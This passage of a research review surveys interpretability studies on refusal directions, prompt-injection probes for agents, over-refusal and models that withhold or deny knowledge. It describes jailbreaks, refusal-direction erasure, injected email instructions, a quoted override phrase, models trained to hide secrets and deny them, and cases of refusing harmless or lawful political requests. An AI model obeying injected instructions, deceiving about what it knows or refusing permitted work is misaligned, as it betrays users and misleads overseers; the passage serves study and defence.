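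The ordering is less clear at the last token, which has the most influence on the first word of the reply. At the third layer, the score was 0.67 for a forbidden concept, 0.39 for an absent one and 0.37 for a requested one. The forbidden concept probably scored highest because its name was closer to the last token. In the example prompts, the instruction to avoid the bear ends with the word "bear", while the request to include it ends with "in the description". The effect at the last token also faded in deeper layers.

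An obvious objection to the whole experiment is that the forbidden word stands in the prompt. A probe that averages over all the tokens in "Do not mention white bear" will find a white bear there, and it would be strange if it didn't. The version that only describes the animal partly answers this. Ramnauth and Scassellati ran it on three models, and the average scores across layers were:

| Model | Concept absent | Description forbidden | Concept requested by name |
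|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

So the probes respond to more than the name. But the prompt still contains a description written to evoke the concept. Isolating the effect of the prohibition would need a sixth version that asks the model to include a large white mammal living in arctic regions. Without it, the experiment shows that telling a model not to mention something doesn't clear the concept from its hidden states, but not that the prohibition keeps it there.

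### Attention to the forbidden words and effects on the answer

Ramnauth and Scassellati found that the model's attention to the forbidden words was, on average, slightly lower when the prompt prohibited the concept than when it asked for it. They had expected a prohibition to increase attention. Each layer runs several attention calculations in parallel, called heads, and a few heads in the middle layers did show the expected increase. In the strongest case, the share of attention on the forbidden words rose by 0.07. The comparison with unrelated prohibitions used only seven pairs of prompts and found no reliable difference on average, although some individual heads differed.

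The effects on what the model wrote were small. Ramnauth and Scassellati scored how similar each answer was in meaning to the concept. The average was 0.275 when the concept was absent, 0.284 when the prompt forbade it and 0.395 when the prompt asked for it. They read the difference between the first two as leakage: an answer that avoids the word "self-harm" may still turn to crisis management and psychiatric care. However, answers written under an unrelated prohibition, such as the one about flowers, scored 0.299, so they were closer to the concept than answers written under a prohibition on the concept itself. Perhaps any "do not mention" instruction shifts the writing a little. (Studies of models that have a secret to keep test this kind of leakage more directly.)

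The comparison is also uneven because the analysis left out answers that named a forbidden concept, which is why the reported rate of explicit mentions is exactly zero for prompts that directly prohibited it. The similarity scores cover 375 of the 408 answers to these prompts. If the other 33 all named the concept, the true rate would be about 8%, not far below the 10% for prompts that never raised it. The exclusion probably also lowers the measured similarity between the answers and the concept. It is hard to tell from the answers alone how much the forbidden concept mattered.

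### Rebound after "do not mention"

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) report something closer to the human effect in *Don't Think of the White Bear*. They built 5,000 prompts from a template with a topic, an instruction not to mention some word, and up to 1,024 tokens of filler. They measured the probability that each of nine open models would produce the forbidden word next. The models ranged from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B, and some had not been trained to follow instructions.

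Their measure of rebound is

$$\Delta(\ell) = \log_2 p(\text{word} \mid \ell) - \mu_{\text{base}}$$

where $\ell$ is the length of the filler, ranked from 0 to 1, and $\mu_{\text{base}}$ is the average log-probability of forbidden words after the longest fillers. A value of 1 means that the word is twice as likely as it is at that baseline. Mann and colleagues found positive values immediately after the instruction in most models. Filler on the same topic gave the strongest rebound, and filler that repeated the surrounding text gave the weakest. GPT-OSS-20B showed little rebound or none.

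The baseline weakens this finding considerably. The long-filler prompts contain the same prohibition, so a positive value means that the forbidden word is more likely just after the prompt has named it than hundreds of tokens later. Language models tend to reuse recent words, so "Paris has an Eiffel tower" might have the same effect as "do not mention the Eiffel tower". The rapid decline fits this explanation, since in every model except GPT-OSS-20B the rebound had fallen to half its peak before the filler reached the 25th percentile of length. Mann and colleagues also define a score that compares each prompt with one that has no prohibition, but their rebound figures use the long-filler baseline. They measured the probability of a single word and didn't have the models write full answers.

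On this reading, the two studies don't conflict. Ramnauth and Scassellati found that a forbidden concept stays easy to detect but is usually no easier to detect than a requested one, and Mann and colleagues' results don't require it to be any easier.

Mann and colleagues also showed that particular attention heads affected the model's prediction, which probe scores alone could not have shown. They disabled the heads of Llama-3-8B-Instruct one at a time and recorded how the probability of the forbidden word changed. About 30% of the heads had been lowering that probability and 27% had been raising it, while the rest made little difference. About 15 to 20 heads accounted for at least 80% of the rebound. The strongest suppressing heads were around layers 8 to 13 and the strongest amplifying ones were in layers 12 to 17, roughly where Ramnauth and Scassellati had found heads with extra attention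 to forbidden words in a closely related model.

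## Whether the model recognises what it refuses

The hidden states behind a refusal almost certainly encode the refused text, but an untrained network's hidden states would too. For the model to recognise the text, its hidden states must also encode what kind of text it is. They would have to encode that the request for the parking message serves a fraud, and that the line in the email is an instruction from someone other than the user, who never asked for the action it calls for.

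A refusal is weak evidence that the model recognises the text as malicious, since the words "card number" alone might be enough to trigger a refusal. To test for recognition, researchers need cases in which the model refuses harmless text or accepts harmful text.

### The refusal direction

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that refusal in chat models depends on a single direction in hidden-state space. To find such a direction, one runs a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones through the model, saves the hidden states at the template's closing marker, averages each set at some layer $l$ and subtracts:

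$$v^{\,l}_{\text{refuse}} = \mu^{\,l}_{\text{harmful}} - \mu^{\,l}_{\text{harmless}}$$

Researchers call this a difference in means. If each hidden state had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones, the direction would be (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0), since only the first number differs.

Refusals depend on this direction. According to earlier work summarised in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), erasing the direction makes models comply with harmful requests without making them worse at other tasks, and adding it makes them refuse even harmless requests.

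It is less clear what the direction represents. The harmful requests in such an experiment are also the ones the model refuses, so the difference between the averages could reflect harm, refusal or both. Several earlier papers assumed that the direction represents harm, and that erasing it makes the model take harmful requests to be harmless. If they were right, a refusal would be good evidence that the model had recognised harm, because the same direction would represent both.

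### Harmfulness at the end of the request, refusal a few tokens later

Zhao and colleagues tested this assumption on the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They compared the hidden states at the last token of the request and at the last of the template tokens that follow it. Both tokens can draw on the whole request through attention. But when the researchers left out those template tokens, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 100% to 85% for Llama 2, from 96% to 59% for Llama 3 and from 98% to 81% for Qwen2. Part of the refusal therefore seems to form only after the request has ended.

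They then computed two averages at each token, one for harmful requests that the model refused and one for harmless requests that it answered. The hidden state $h$ of any other request gets the score

$$s = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{answered harmless}})$$

where the cosine is 1 for two lists of numbers that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. A positive score puts the request nearer to the refused harmful ones. Requests that the model handled correctly can't show whether harm or refusal drives the score, since the two always go together. So Zhao and colleagues scored the model's mistakes, and found this pattern on average:

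| Request | At the end of the request | At the closing marker |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answered | Nearer to refused harmful requests | Nearer to answered harmless requests |
| Harmless, but the model refused | Nearer to answered harmless requests | Nearer to refused harmful requests |

The result at the closing marker is close to unavoidable, because the model generates its first word from the hidden state there, so that state has to differ between a refusal and an answer. The result at the end of the request is more informative, because the hidden states there differ mainly by whether the request is harmful, regardless of whether the model goes on to refuse it.

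Subtracting the averages at the end of the request gives a second direction, for harmfulness. Adding it to harmless requests at the best layer of Llama 3 made the model refuse 94% of them, compared with 100% for the refusal direction. The effect was much weaker on the other two models. The two directions overlapped very little on Llama 2, with a cosine of about 0.1.

Both directions can produce refusals, so the steering results alone don't show that the directions represent different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore followed each request with the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?", which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". If the user asks how to kill the lights in their room, for example, the right answer is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction began to flip such answers to "Certainly", and subtracting it from harmful requests flipped answers from "Certainly"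 to "No". Adding the refusal direction mostly left the "No" answers unchanged.

This experiment's evidence about the harmfulness direction is convincing. The same change makes the model refuse a request and answer "Certainly" when asked whether the request could cause harm, so the direction can't just push the model towards negative words. The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker, because if that direction pushes the model towards words like "No", the reply would stay "No" even if the model's judgement had changed.

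Models that fail to refuse provide further support. Zhao and colleagues looked at several known types of jailbreak, prompts that get a model to answer what it normally refuses. Some types lowered the refusal score while the harmfulness score often stayed high, but rewriting requests persuasively sometimes lowered the harmfulness score too. After they fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance, the models began to answer harmful requests, but the harmfulness scores of those requests barely changed.

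### Probes for injected instructions

A harmfulness direction may not help much with the email, because forwarding an invoice is an ordinary task when the woman asks for it. The problem here is that a stranger asked. Researchers who study injected instructions therefore look for a different property.

An early method looked for a change in the model's task. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, saved the last token's hidden state twice, once after the model had read only the user's task and once after it had read the task and a document, and subtracted one from the other:

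$$\Delta = h(\text{task} + \text{document}) - h(\text{task})$$

A linear classifier trained on these differences had an AUROC above 0.99 on six models, even with kinds of attack absent from its training data. The injected tasks in training were harmless, such as trivia questions and translation. The classifier also responded more strongly to a question phrased as a direct instruction than to the same question when it occurred naturally in the text. It therefore detects new instructions rather than malice. Abdelnabi and colleagues intended this, because they think a model shouldn't follow any instruction it finds in a document.

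Their main setting had one task followed by retrieved text, but an email agent takes many steps and may encounter the attack at any of them. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected tens of thousands of runs per model from AgentDojo, a benchmark with a simulated bank, office workspace, Slack and travel agency. It labelled each point where the agent was about to act as positive if the most recent tool output contained an injected instruction, whether or not the agent then followed it. So if the agent opens three emails one at a time and only the second contains the invoice instruction, the point after the second email is positive and the other two are negative.

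Dong and colleagues trained linear probes on 8 combinations of application, attack and developer's instructions, then tested them on 16 combinations in which all three were new. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.934 to 0.979 across eight open-weight models, from Qwen3.5-2B to Kimi-K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Random directions averaged between 0.46 and 0.59. The published figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked each model's best layer on the same data they used to report its score.

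They also ran the same transcripts through the base versions of two of the models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions or to refuse. Probes on these base models reached 0.964 and 0.945. The signal evidently doesn't require safety training, so it may have little to do with recognising the text as an attack.

Two other results also suggest that the probe picks up something in the transcript that any model of this type would encode, rather than one agent's reaction to being attacked. In Qwen3.5-9B, the probe worked best at the second of 32 layers, which seems early for a judgement about who is entitled to give instructions. When Qwen3-8B was given transcripts from other models' runs, its probe did about as well as those models' own probes.

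Dong and colleagues tried to find out what that something is. For each of 128 statements about the input, they placed a two-option question at the start of a model's reasoning and read the probability of each option. They then ranked the statements by how well these probabilities tracked both the probe's score and the true label. "Prompt-injection risk is present" did not come first for any model, and for Gemma-4-31B it came 87th. The best match for Qwen3-8B was "A tool output contains a directive about how I should respond." That is close to recognising an attack, but many harmless emails also contain directives.

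### Position, length and formatting

The probes may score well without detecting the injection at all. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, used the same recipe to train probes on six open models and compared them with a classifier that has no access to the model or the text. The classifier's only inputs are seven numbers, four describing the position in the conversation and three giving the lengths of the prompt and the tool outputs. Its AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98 in applications from the training data and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones, close to the probes' 0.97 to 1.00.

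Seven numbers are enough because the negative examples are other moments from the same attacked runs, and in AgentDojo the attack arrives at predictable points and usually makes the tool output longer. An agent that has just read a long output midway through a run has therefore probably just read an injection. Testing on new applications doesn't expose the problem because the pattern holds there too.

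Kale and Vishwanath therefore compared each attack with harmless cases at the same moment of the same task:

- a "clean twin", which is that moment in a run without the injection
- a look-alike, with the attack's formatting around a harmless notice
- a harmless instruction to a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop

They then trained new probes whose negative examples included clean twins and look-alikes but no harmless instructions to humans. The table gives the median percentage of cases that each kind of probe flagged at its default threshold. The plain-text attacks are the attacker's request without its formatting, so a good probe should flag only those.

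| Case | Standard probe, familiar applications | With matched cases, familiar applications | Standard probe, new applications | With matched cases, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80 | 17 | 70 | 6 |
| Look-alike | 98 | 11 | 94 | 10 |
| Harmless instruction | 90 | 33 | 82 | 15 |
| Plain-text attack | 98 | 96 | 95 | 58 |

A standard probe mostly responds to the point in the conversation and to text that looks like an instruction. If 1% of tool outputs in familiar applications contained attacks, it would flag about 315,000 of every million outputs, of which at most 10,000 could be real attacks. The probe trained with matched cases would flag 74,000.

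Some of the original finding holds, because the hidden states do carry information about the injection itself. Even the standard probes ranked an attack above a clean twin with a median AUROC of 0.87 in familiar applications and 0.90 in new ones. Matched training raised these to 0.98 and 0.92, while the seven-number classifier scored only 0.65 to 0.75 on the same comparison. Part of the 0.98 may arise because AgentDojo reuses the same attacker's bank account and email address, but the new applications share none of these. In new applications, the probes' performance varied by model, and both kinds did poorly on Qwen3.5-9B.

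But Kale and Vishwanath also trained a simple classifier on word frequencies in the latest tool output, using the same matched data, and it separated attacks from clean twins at least as well as the probe did. A program can count words without recognising an attack, so the probe's equal accuracy is not evidence that the model recognises one. However, with a threshold set on the training applications, the probe on the hidden states caught 82% of successful attacks in new applications, while the word counter caught 38%, so the probe seems to rely on something more general than particular words.

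Dong and colleagues' headline range of 0.934 to 0.979 overlaps with scores achievable from position and length, so it isn't enough by itself to establish that models recognise attacks. Their Qwen3-8B probes also reached 0.965 on data from two other benchmarks. Kale and Vishwanath didn't test that data, so the same shortcuts may or may not work there.

### Detecting an attack and resisting it

An injected instruction can be easy to detect in the hidden states of a model that obeys it. Dong and colleagues tested their probes on injections that another model had rewritten until they worked, and the AUROC was 0.999 on Qwen3-8B and 0.992 on Gemma-4-31B. Adding "Do not encode IPI exposure awareness in latent space" to the injected text (IPI stands for indirect prompt injection) didn't hide it from the probes, which is unsurprising because that sentence would be odd in an email. Sometimes the model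 even acknowledges the risk in its output and then does nothing about it.

Dong and colleagues call this a gap between knowledge and action, and built a defence to close it. Whenever the probe's score passes 0.5, a program inserts a short warning about injected instructions at the start of the model's reasoning. This cut the success rate of a set of difficult attacks from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero for Qwen3.5-27B. Inserting the warning at every step worked about as well against attacks, but Qwen3-8B then completed only 54% of ordinary tasks, compared with 69% when the warning depended on the probe's score.

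The defence works, but it is indirect evidence about what the model recognised, because the model resists in response to the warning and the probe only determines when the warning is given. The experiment shows that these models can resist an attack after a warning, but not that using the signal the probe reads would have been enough for them to resist without one.

Another way to study the gap is to compare attacks that worked with attacks that failed. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), Gupta and Tembey, who work at the security company Operant AI, adapted five ways of reading a model's internal state to the same prompts. They used 2,000 injections per model and measured how well each method separated successful and unsuccessful attacks from the same 1,000 harmless prompts:

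| What the method reads (AUROC) | Qwen3.6-35B, attack worked | Qwen3.6-35B, attack failed | Gemma-4-26B, attack worked | Gemma-4-26B, attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence of an injection, at the last prompt token | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Attack-related concepts the model may be about to express | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Exposure, following Dong and colleagues | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
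| Resemblance of the injected text to a system message | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Attention moving away from the user's task | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |

Probes for the presence of an injection did best on attacks that the model resisted, while detection based on attention did best on attacks that succeeded. The attention result makes sense, because a model can hardly follow an instruction without attending to it. On Gemma, the method based on attack-related concepts was barely better than guessing when the attack succeeded.

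This is consistent with models resisting the attacks they recognise, but the attacks that failed are different texts from the ones that succeeded. An email containing "ignore previous system instructions" is probably easier both to detect and to resist, without either causing the other. Gupta and Tembey had also replaced some failed attacks with rewritten versions that worked. The concept method also uses hidden states from the reply, so if the reply warns about the injection, the method may just be detecting the warning.

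The adapted version of Dong and colleagues' probe reached only 0.836 overall on Qwen and 0.683 on Gemma. This is another reason not to treat the original figures as a general rate of recognition, though it isn't a failed replication, because the models and prompts were different.

Some successful attacks may involve no gap, because the model mistakes the stranger's words for the user's. Gupta and Tembey describe an experiment in which Ye and colleagues measured how closely the hidden states of injected text resembled those of the user's text. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the resemblance was weakest and 70% when it was strongest. When the resemblance is strong, the model may register the instruction correctly but be wrong about who wrote it.

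### When a model refuses what it does not judge harmful

Models also refuse safe requests, which researchers call over-refusal. Zhao and colleagues tested each model on the prompts it had refused from XSTest, the set of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. They averaged the harmfulness score at the end of the request over all layers and counted how often the average classified the request correctly. They did the same for harmful requests that the model had answered.

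| Requests the model handled wrongly | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless but refused: % scored as harmless | 100.0 | 78.5 | 91.6 |
| Harmful but answered: % scored as harmful | 93.9 | 59.3 | 54.6 |

On this measure, most of the refused safe prompts did not register as harmful. If the model refuses to explain how to kill the lights, something shallow, such as the word "kill", may have triggered the refusal, and the model probably did not recognise any harm in the request. We therefore can't infer from the refusals of these prompts that the model recognised harm.

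Of the harmful requests that Qwen2 answered, the score classed only 55% as harmful, a less clear result than the averages suggested. For the rest, either the model didn't recognise the harm or the score failed to detect that it had, and this experiment doesn't show which. The percentages cover only prompts that the models got wrong, so they don't show how common over-refusal is. Newer models may well refuse far fewer safe prompts.

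Researchers can also ask a model directly for its judgement of a request. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity. Some asked for help organising other people, for example to sign a petition, while others asked only for help expressing an opinion. The researchers had four Chinese-developed models classify the requests without carrying them out. Three of them, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6, always gave a label. Of the requests that criticised a government without organising anyone, these three correctly labelled 95% as non-mobilizing.

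The same three models refused 127 (20.6%) of the 618 requests they had labelled non-mobilizing. The rate was 35.1% for DeepSeek, 17.6% for Qwen and 7.9% for Kimi. Liu and colleagues call the overall figure provisional. It counts most requests twice, because they asked for each label in two wordings, and it pairs labels the models gave in Chinese with refusals of the English versions of the requests.

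So these refusals don't come from an inability to tell organising from criticism. It's less certain that they contradict the models' own judgement, because a model that treats criticism of the Chinese government as off limits could consistently refuse a request it had labelled non-mobilizing. The four Chinese-developed models together refused 86% of requests about China and 24% of otherwise identical requests about foreign countries. Kimi helped organise a petition in a Canadian city but not in Chinese ones. Liu and colleagues also counted blocks by a platform's content review as refusals, so a few of the 127 may not come from the models.

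The fourth model, Doubao, refused to give a label 61 of the 72 times the request to be classified was about organising political activity in China, and almost never otherwise. Something in the system therefore distinguishes these requests from the rest by subject, but the refusals don't show whether Doubao would have labelled the requests correctly.

### When recognition happens

Most of these experiments measure a single moment, just before the reply. Recognition might build up gradually over earlier layers, or come later.

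In an unreviewed post on the forum LessWrong, Hoffend (2025), a student, ran Llama-3.1-70B on 300 sets of three prompts: a harmless question, a paraphrase of it, and a version with a harmful purpose but no obvious trigger words. At each of the model's 80 layers, Hoffend measured how much further the representation of the harmful version was from that of the original than the paraphrase's was. For ordinary harmful requests, this gap grew from about 0.002 at the first layer to about 0.35 at the last. For jailbreak prompts, it peaked around layer 66 and then fell by 51%, compared with 6–13% for the other prompts.

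Hoffend takes the steady growth as a sign of genuine comprehension. But the harmful versions also differed from the originals in length and detail, and a harmless question that differed just as much might have produced the same curve. Hoffend acknowledges that the post lacks harmless prompts in jailbreak formatting, so the formatting itself could have caused the later fall. This single result on one model is compatible with gradual recognition but doesn't establish it.

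Dong and colleagues found that the signal of an injected instruction was strongest around the start of the assistant's turn in the two models they checked. The signal could persist through the model's reasoning, but it was weaker once the model had written its next tool call. A monitor that checked only then would be more likely to miss the attack.

A model could in principle also recognise what a request is for only after it has begun to reply, because it processes its own words as it writes them. A probe at the closing marker would miss this because it runs before the reply begins. Since recognition could come this late, a model that starts to help and then stops with an apology may not have recognised the request at the outset.

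## Whether the model works out the answer it withholds

An accountant asked what her colleague earns may decline to say, and her refusal sounds the same whatever went on in her mind. She may never have known the figure, or she may know it but turn down such questions without thinking about them. The figure may also have come to mind at once, or she may have had the whole sentence ready and stopped herself.

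People who say that a language model "knew the answer and held it back" could likewise be making any of three claims:

- Knowledge: the model could still give the answer under some other circumstances.
- Retrieval: reading the question makes the answer available in the model's hidden states.
- Composition: the model puts together the answer it would have given, then produces a refusal in its place.

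To compose an answer, a model must have the relevant knowledge and retrieve it, but it could have that knowledge without retrieving it or composing an answer. Recovering the exact prompt from hidden states doesn't show whether the model has the knowledge, retrieves it, or composes an answer, because the answer usually isn't in the prompt.

A model probably doesn't compose a long answer in full before refusing, because it chooses each token in light of the ones before it. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* points out that a chat model without a reasoning trace has to decide whether to refuse before it produces its first token. At that point it could have something like a gist of the parking message, which might be sixty tokens long, but not the wording. It could already have worked out a number or a single word, because one pass through the layers is enough to produce either. Reasoning models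 can also draft an answer in their reasoning text, and *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek's reasoning and final output differed most on politically sensitive prompts.

### Estimates that chat models decline to give

Shrivastava and Holtzman provide the most detailed evidence for the knowledge claim. They wrote questions about 222 countries, 939 occupations, 2,282 political leaders and 1,000 invented people. Each question asked for a number that a chat model might decline to estimate, such as the average IQ of a country's people or the share of an occupation with a criminal record. Three small open models, Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 2 2B and Yi 6B, refused 63% of the time on average.

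Many of these questions have no reliable answer, so the researchers didn't test whether the models were right. They used known jailbreaks to get an answer from each model and then tried to predict that answer from the model's hidden states. To get the hidden states, they gave the model the sentence "This document describes" followed by the name of the entity, and saved the last token's state at every layer. If $A$ has one row of hidden-state numbers for each entity and $y$ lists the model's answers, the probe's weights are

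$$\hat{w} = (A^{\top}A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^{\top}y$$

The term $\lambda$ penalises large weights. Without it, the regression could fit the training answers perfectly but fail to predict new ones, because each state contains thousands of numbers and there are only 222 countries.

Predicted and actual answers for entities left out of the fitting correlated at around 0.7 for most questions with Gemma 2 9B, and above 0.9 for some. A correlation of 0.7 means the predictions account for about half of the variation in the answers, and 0.9 means about four-fifths. The two smaller models did significantly worse, though many of their correlations were around 0.6. Countries gave the best results on average, while political leaders and invented people gave much weaker ones. These figures are for the best layer, so they are probably a little too high.

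The study's main limit is that the model was not refusing anything when the researchers saved these states. It had read a neutral sentence about, say, Norway, and nobody had asked it about IQ. Another test used states from the jailbreak prompts, but the model answered those prompts. Because none of the states came from a refused request, the study supports the knowledge claim but can't establish composition, and it doesn't directly test retrieval. If anything, it makes retrieval harder to test, because information that is available after a bare mention of Norway would also be present during a refusal, whether or not the question had prompted it.

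Gemma 2 9B also rarely or never refused to provide some of the "refused" knowledge. It declined to estimate an occupation's IQ 80% of the time, but declined to estimate the percentage of women only 10% of the time and never declined to estimate yearly income. Shrivastava and Holtzman highlight IQ and the percentage of women as their two examples for occupations.

### Stored estimates or answers made up on the spot

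The correlation can be strong even if the model has no estimate of Norway's average IQ stored anywhere. Its hidden state might encode only that Norway is rich and European. If the jailbroken model bases its guesses on wealth, a regression can learn to compute the same guesses from wealth.

Shrivastava and Holtzman trained probes on the base models' own states and answers, then applied them unchanged to the chat models. On many questions, these probes predicted the chat models' jailbroken answers about as well as probes trained on the chat models themselves. This is good evidence that post-training left much of the underlying information in place and in the same format, but that information could still be about wealth rather than the withheld answer.

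They also asked the chat models to compare pairs, for example which of two occupations has the higher average IQ. From 15,000 comparisons per question, they estimated a score $s_i$ for each entity with the Bradley–Terry model, in which

$$P(i \text{ is chosen over } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}}$$

For Gemma 2 9B, the rank correlation between these scores and the probe's predictions was above 0.7 for both IQ and the percentage of women in occupations. The agreement was stronger on average for countries. Sample size may partly explain this, since each country appears about 135 times in 15,000 comparisons, each occupation 32 times and each political leader 13 times.

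This suggests that the model draws on the same information in both tasks, but it may still make up each answer on the spot. If it chooses the occupation it associates with more education, and also guesses IQ from education when forced to give a number, the scores will agree even if the model has no stored IQ figures. The researchers also needed a jailbreak to get the comparisons, so this isn't a case of refused knowledge surfacing in an ordinary task.

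Shrivastava and Holtzman interpret their evidence in two ways. With one of the two jailbreaks, taking the states from the jailbreak prompt instead of the neutral sentence raised nearly all the correlations by more than 0.1. With the other, the changes ranged from -0.3 to +0.9. They first say this may mean the models invent answers in response to the jailbreak, but later call the improvement surprisingly small and take it as a preliminary sign that the models don't. The first reading seems at least as natural for the questions where the correlation rose a lot.

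There is nothing to know about the 1,000 invented people, so any number the model gives for them is made up. Refusing to state such a person's age is also a different kind of refusal from declining to rank countries by IQ. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared matched prompts of the two kinds in six models. At every layer, the hidden states for the two kinds of refusal were less alike than those for the corresponding control prompts. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found some internal signals that are active almost only for entities the model knows, and others that are active almost only for entities it doesn't. Strengthening the "known" signal during a question about a made-up athlete made the model more likely to invent an answer. So when a refusal reflects ignorance, getting past it may produce a made-up answer rather than a withheld one.

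The claim that a model knows the answer it withholds is better supported for questions that have right answers. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) found in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* that two open models answered hazardous-knowledge test items correctly about as often when they had refused the open-ended version as when they had not.

### Models trained to hide a word

Researchers can be more certain of what a model is withholding if they train the secret into it themselves. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to play a game in which the model gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The word did not appear in the training conversations or the prompts, so each model had to infer it from the hints it was learning to give.

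The researchers looked for the secret word with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the hidden state of an earlier layer. In the model whose word was "smile", that word's probability peaked around layers 30 to 37, although the model never wrote it. In ten replies from each of the 20 models, the secret word was among the five most likely candidates at least once for 75% of the models, and was the most likely at least once for 35%.

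This is evidence that models retrieve a word while giving hints about it, but it doesn't show that they retrieve anything during a refusal. A model can hardly give hints about smiling without using the concept. Another language model that saw only the hints worked out the word at least once for 95% of the models.

The same group then studied direct questions in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025). They trained models to hide a word, an encoded instruction or the user's gender. One model gave advice suited to a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. During one denial, its hidden states contained strong signals of "female". The researchers say they picked this example for clarity, so it shows that a model can retrieve the answer while denying that it knows it, but not how often this happens.

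They also measured how well a smaller model could guess the secret after a direct question, with and without information from the hidden states. The extra information helped with the instruction and the gender but was little help with the hidden word. They attribute this to the model's ability to refuse without accessing its secret, which would mean the secret is active in only a fraction of replies. If so, a model that refuses may not have retrieved the secret at all.

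The failure to find the word is weaker evidence than a success would have been. Training had strongly suppressed the English word itself, and the logit lens detects only that word, so it could miss an active concept. Detection of the hidden word was much better in an earlier draft, but that was because the models had trained only on conversations related to the secret, which biased their hidden states towards it. The group fixed this by adding ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data. The 20 models in the first study also trained only on the game, so their 75% may be inflated in the same way.

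### Models censored on political topics

A secret trained into a model with a few hundred conversations may not resemble anything in a commercial model. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, therefore studied open models from Chinese developers, which have learned to avoid or distort subjects such as the Tiananmen protests. The researchers wrote 90 questions and collected over 1,500 relevant facts. The models occasionally answered correctly, which suggests that they had the knowledge.

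For one of them, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, ten replies per question together contained 26% of the facts. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on honesty examples unrelated to these subjects, the figure was 73%. Those examples couldn't have taught the model the missing facts, so it must have learned them before the fine-tuning.

This strongly supports the knowledge claim, but it applies less directly to refusals. Casademunt and colleagues preferred questions that sometimes got a true answer over questions that the models always refused, and many of the bad replies were falsehoods. When the researchers presented the Qwen models' own replies as another model's work, the models judged their accuracy nearly as well as GPT-4.1 mini did. A model can therefore retrieve the relevant facts when asked to check a reply, but this doesn't show whether it retrieved them while writing the falsehood.

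In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) tried to remove the censorship from four open models by computing a direction for political sensitivity in each and erasing it. He then gave them 32 sensitive prompts. Three of the models produced accurate facts. The fourth made up historical events, with a confabulation rate of 72%. Frank attributes this to the model's factual knowledge being entangled with its censorship.

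The three successes show that the knowledge survived, but they don't show that the censored model had retrieved it. Removing the direction changes the model's computation, so it may retrieve the facts only because nothing steers it away from them. The same objection applies to any method that gets a model past a refusal, since the answer comes from a run in which the model didn't refuse.

### Reading the answer while the model refuses

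To support the claim that a model retrieves the answer it withholds, researchers have to read that answer from the run in which it refuses. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closest to this in *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*. They gave Qwen2.5-7B questions with two options, A and B, and ran each question twice, once telling the model to answer and once telling it to refuse and not to reveal the correct option. In the refusing runs the model never answered, but a linear probe recovered the correct letter perfectly from the token at which it refused.

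So a model can work out which option is correct and still refuse. When the answer is a single letter, working it out is close to composing it. But both options were in the prompt, so the model only had to choose between them. It also refused because it was instructed to, not because of its safety training, and an instruction not to reveal "the correct option" might prompt the model to identify it. The probe may also be detecting features of the question rather than the model's answer, which is why *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) requires probes to beat predictions made from the question's text alone.

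Liu, Wang and colleagues then replaced the hidden state at the final position of the refusing run with the state from the answering run. This single replacement, at any layer from 16 to 26, made the correct letter the preferred option every time. But the replacement state came from a run that was about to answer and could already have contained the answer, so the result doesn't show that the refusing run had worked it out.

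A less prominent result suggests that the model may not prepare an answer and then withhold it. In the unedited runs where the model refused, its output scores favoured the correct letter over the wrong one only 50% of the time, no better than chance. If the model had prepared "B" and then refused, one might expect B still to score above A. Suppression could have removed that difference too, so the result isn't decisive, but it does mean that the probe found information the model's output step wasn't using.

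*Can Activation Oracles Bypass Safety Training?* reports that compliant content could be read from a model's activations when it refused harmful requests, with the caveat that the model reading them may have reconstructed the request and answered it itself.

### An experiment to separate retrieval from composition

A better test would use questions whose answers aren't in the prompt and that require another step after the model recalls the facts. The facts can be harmless. For example, researchers could train a model to decline all questions about capital cities, then ask it whether the capital of Norway or the capital of Chile comes first in the alphabet. To pick out Oslo, the model would have to compare the names Oslo and Santiago as well as recall them.

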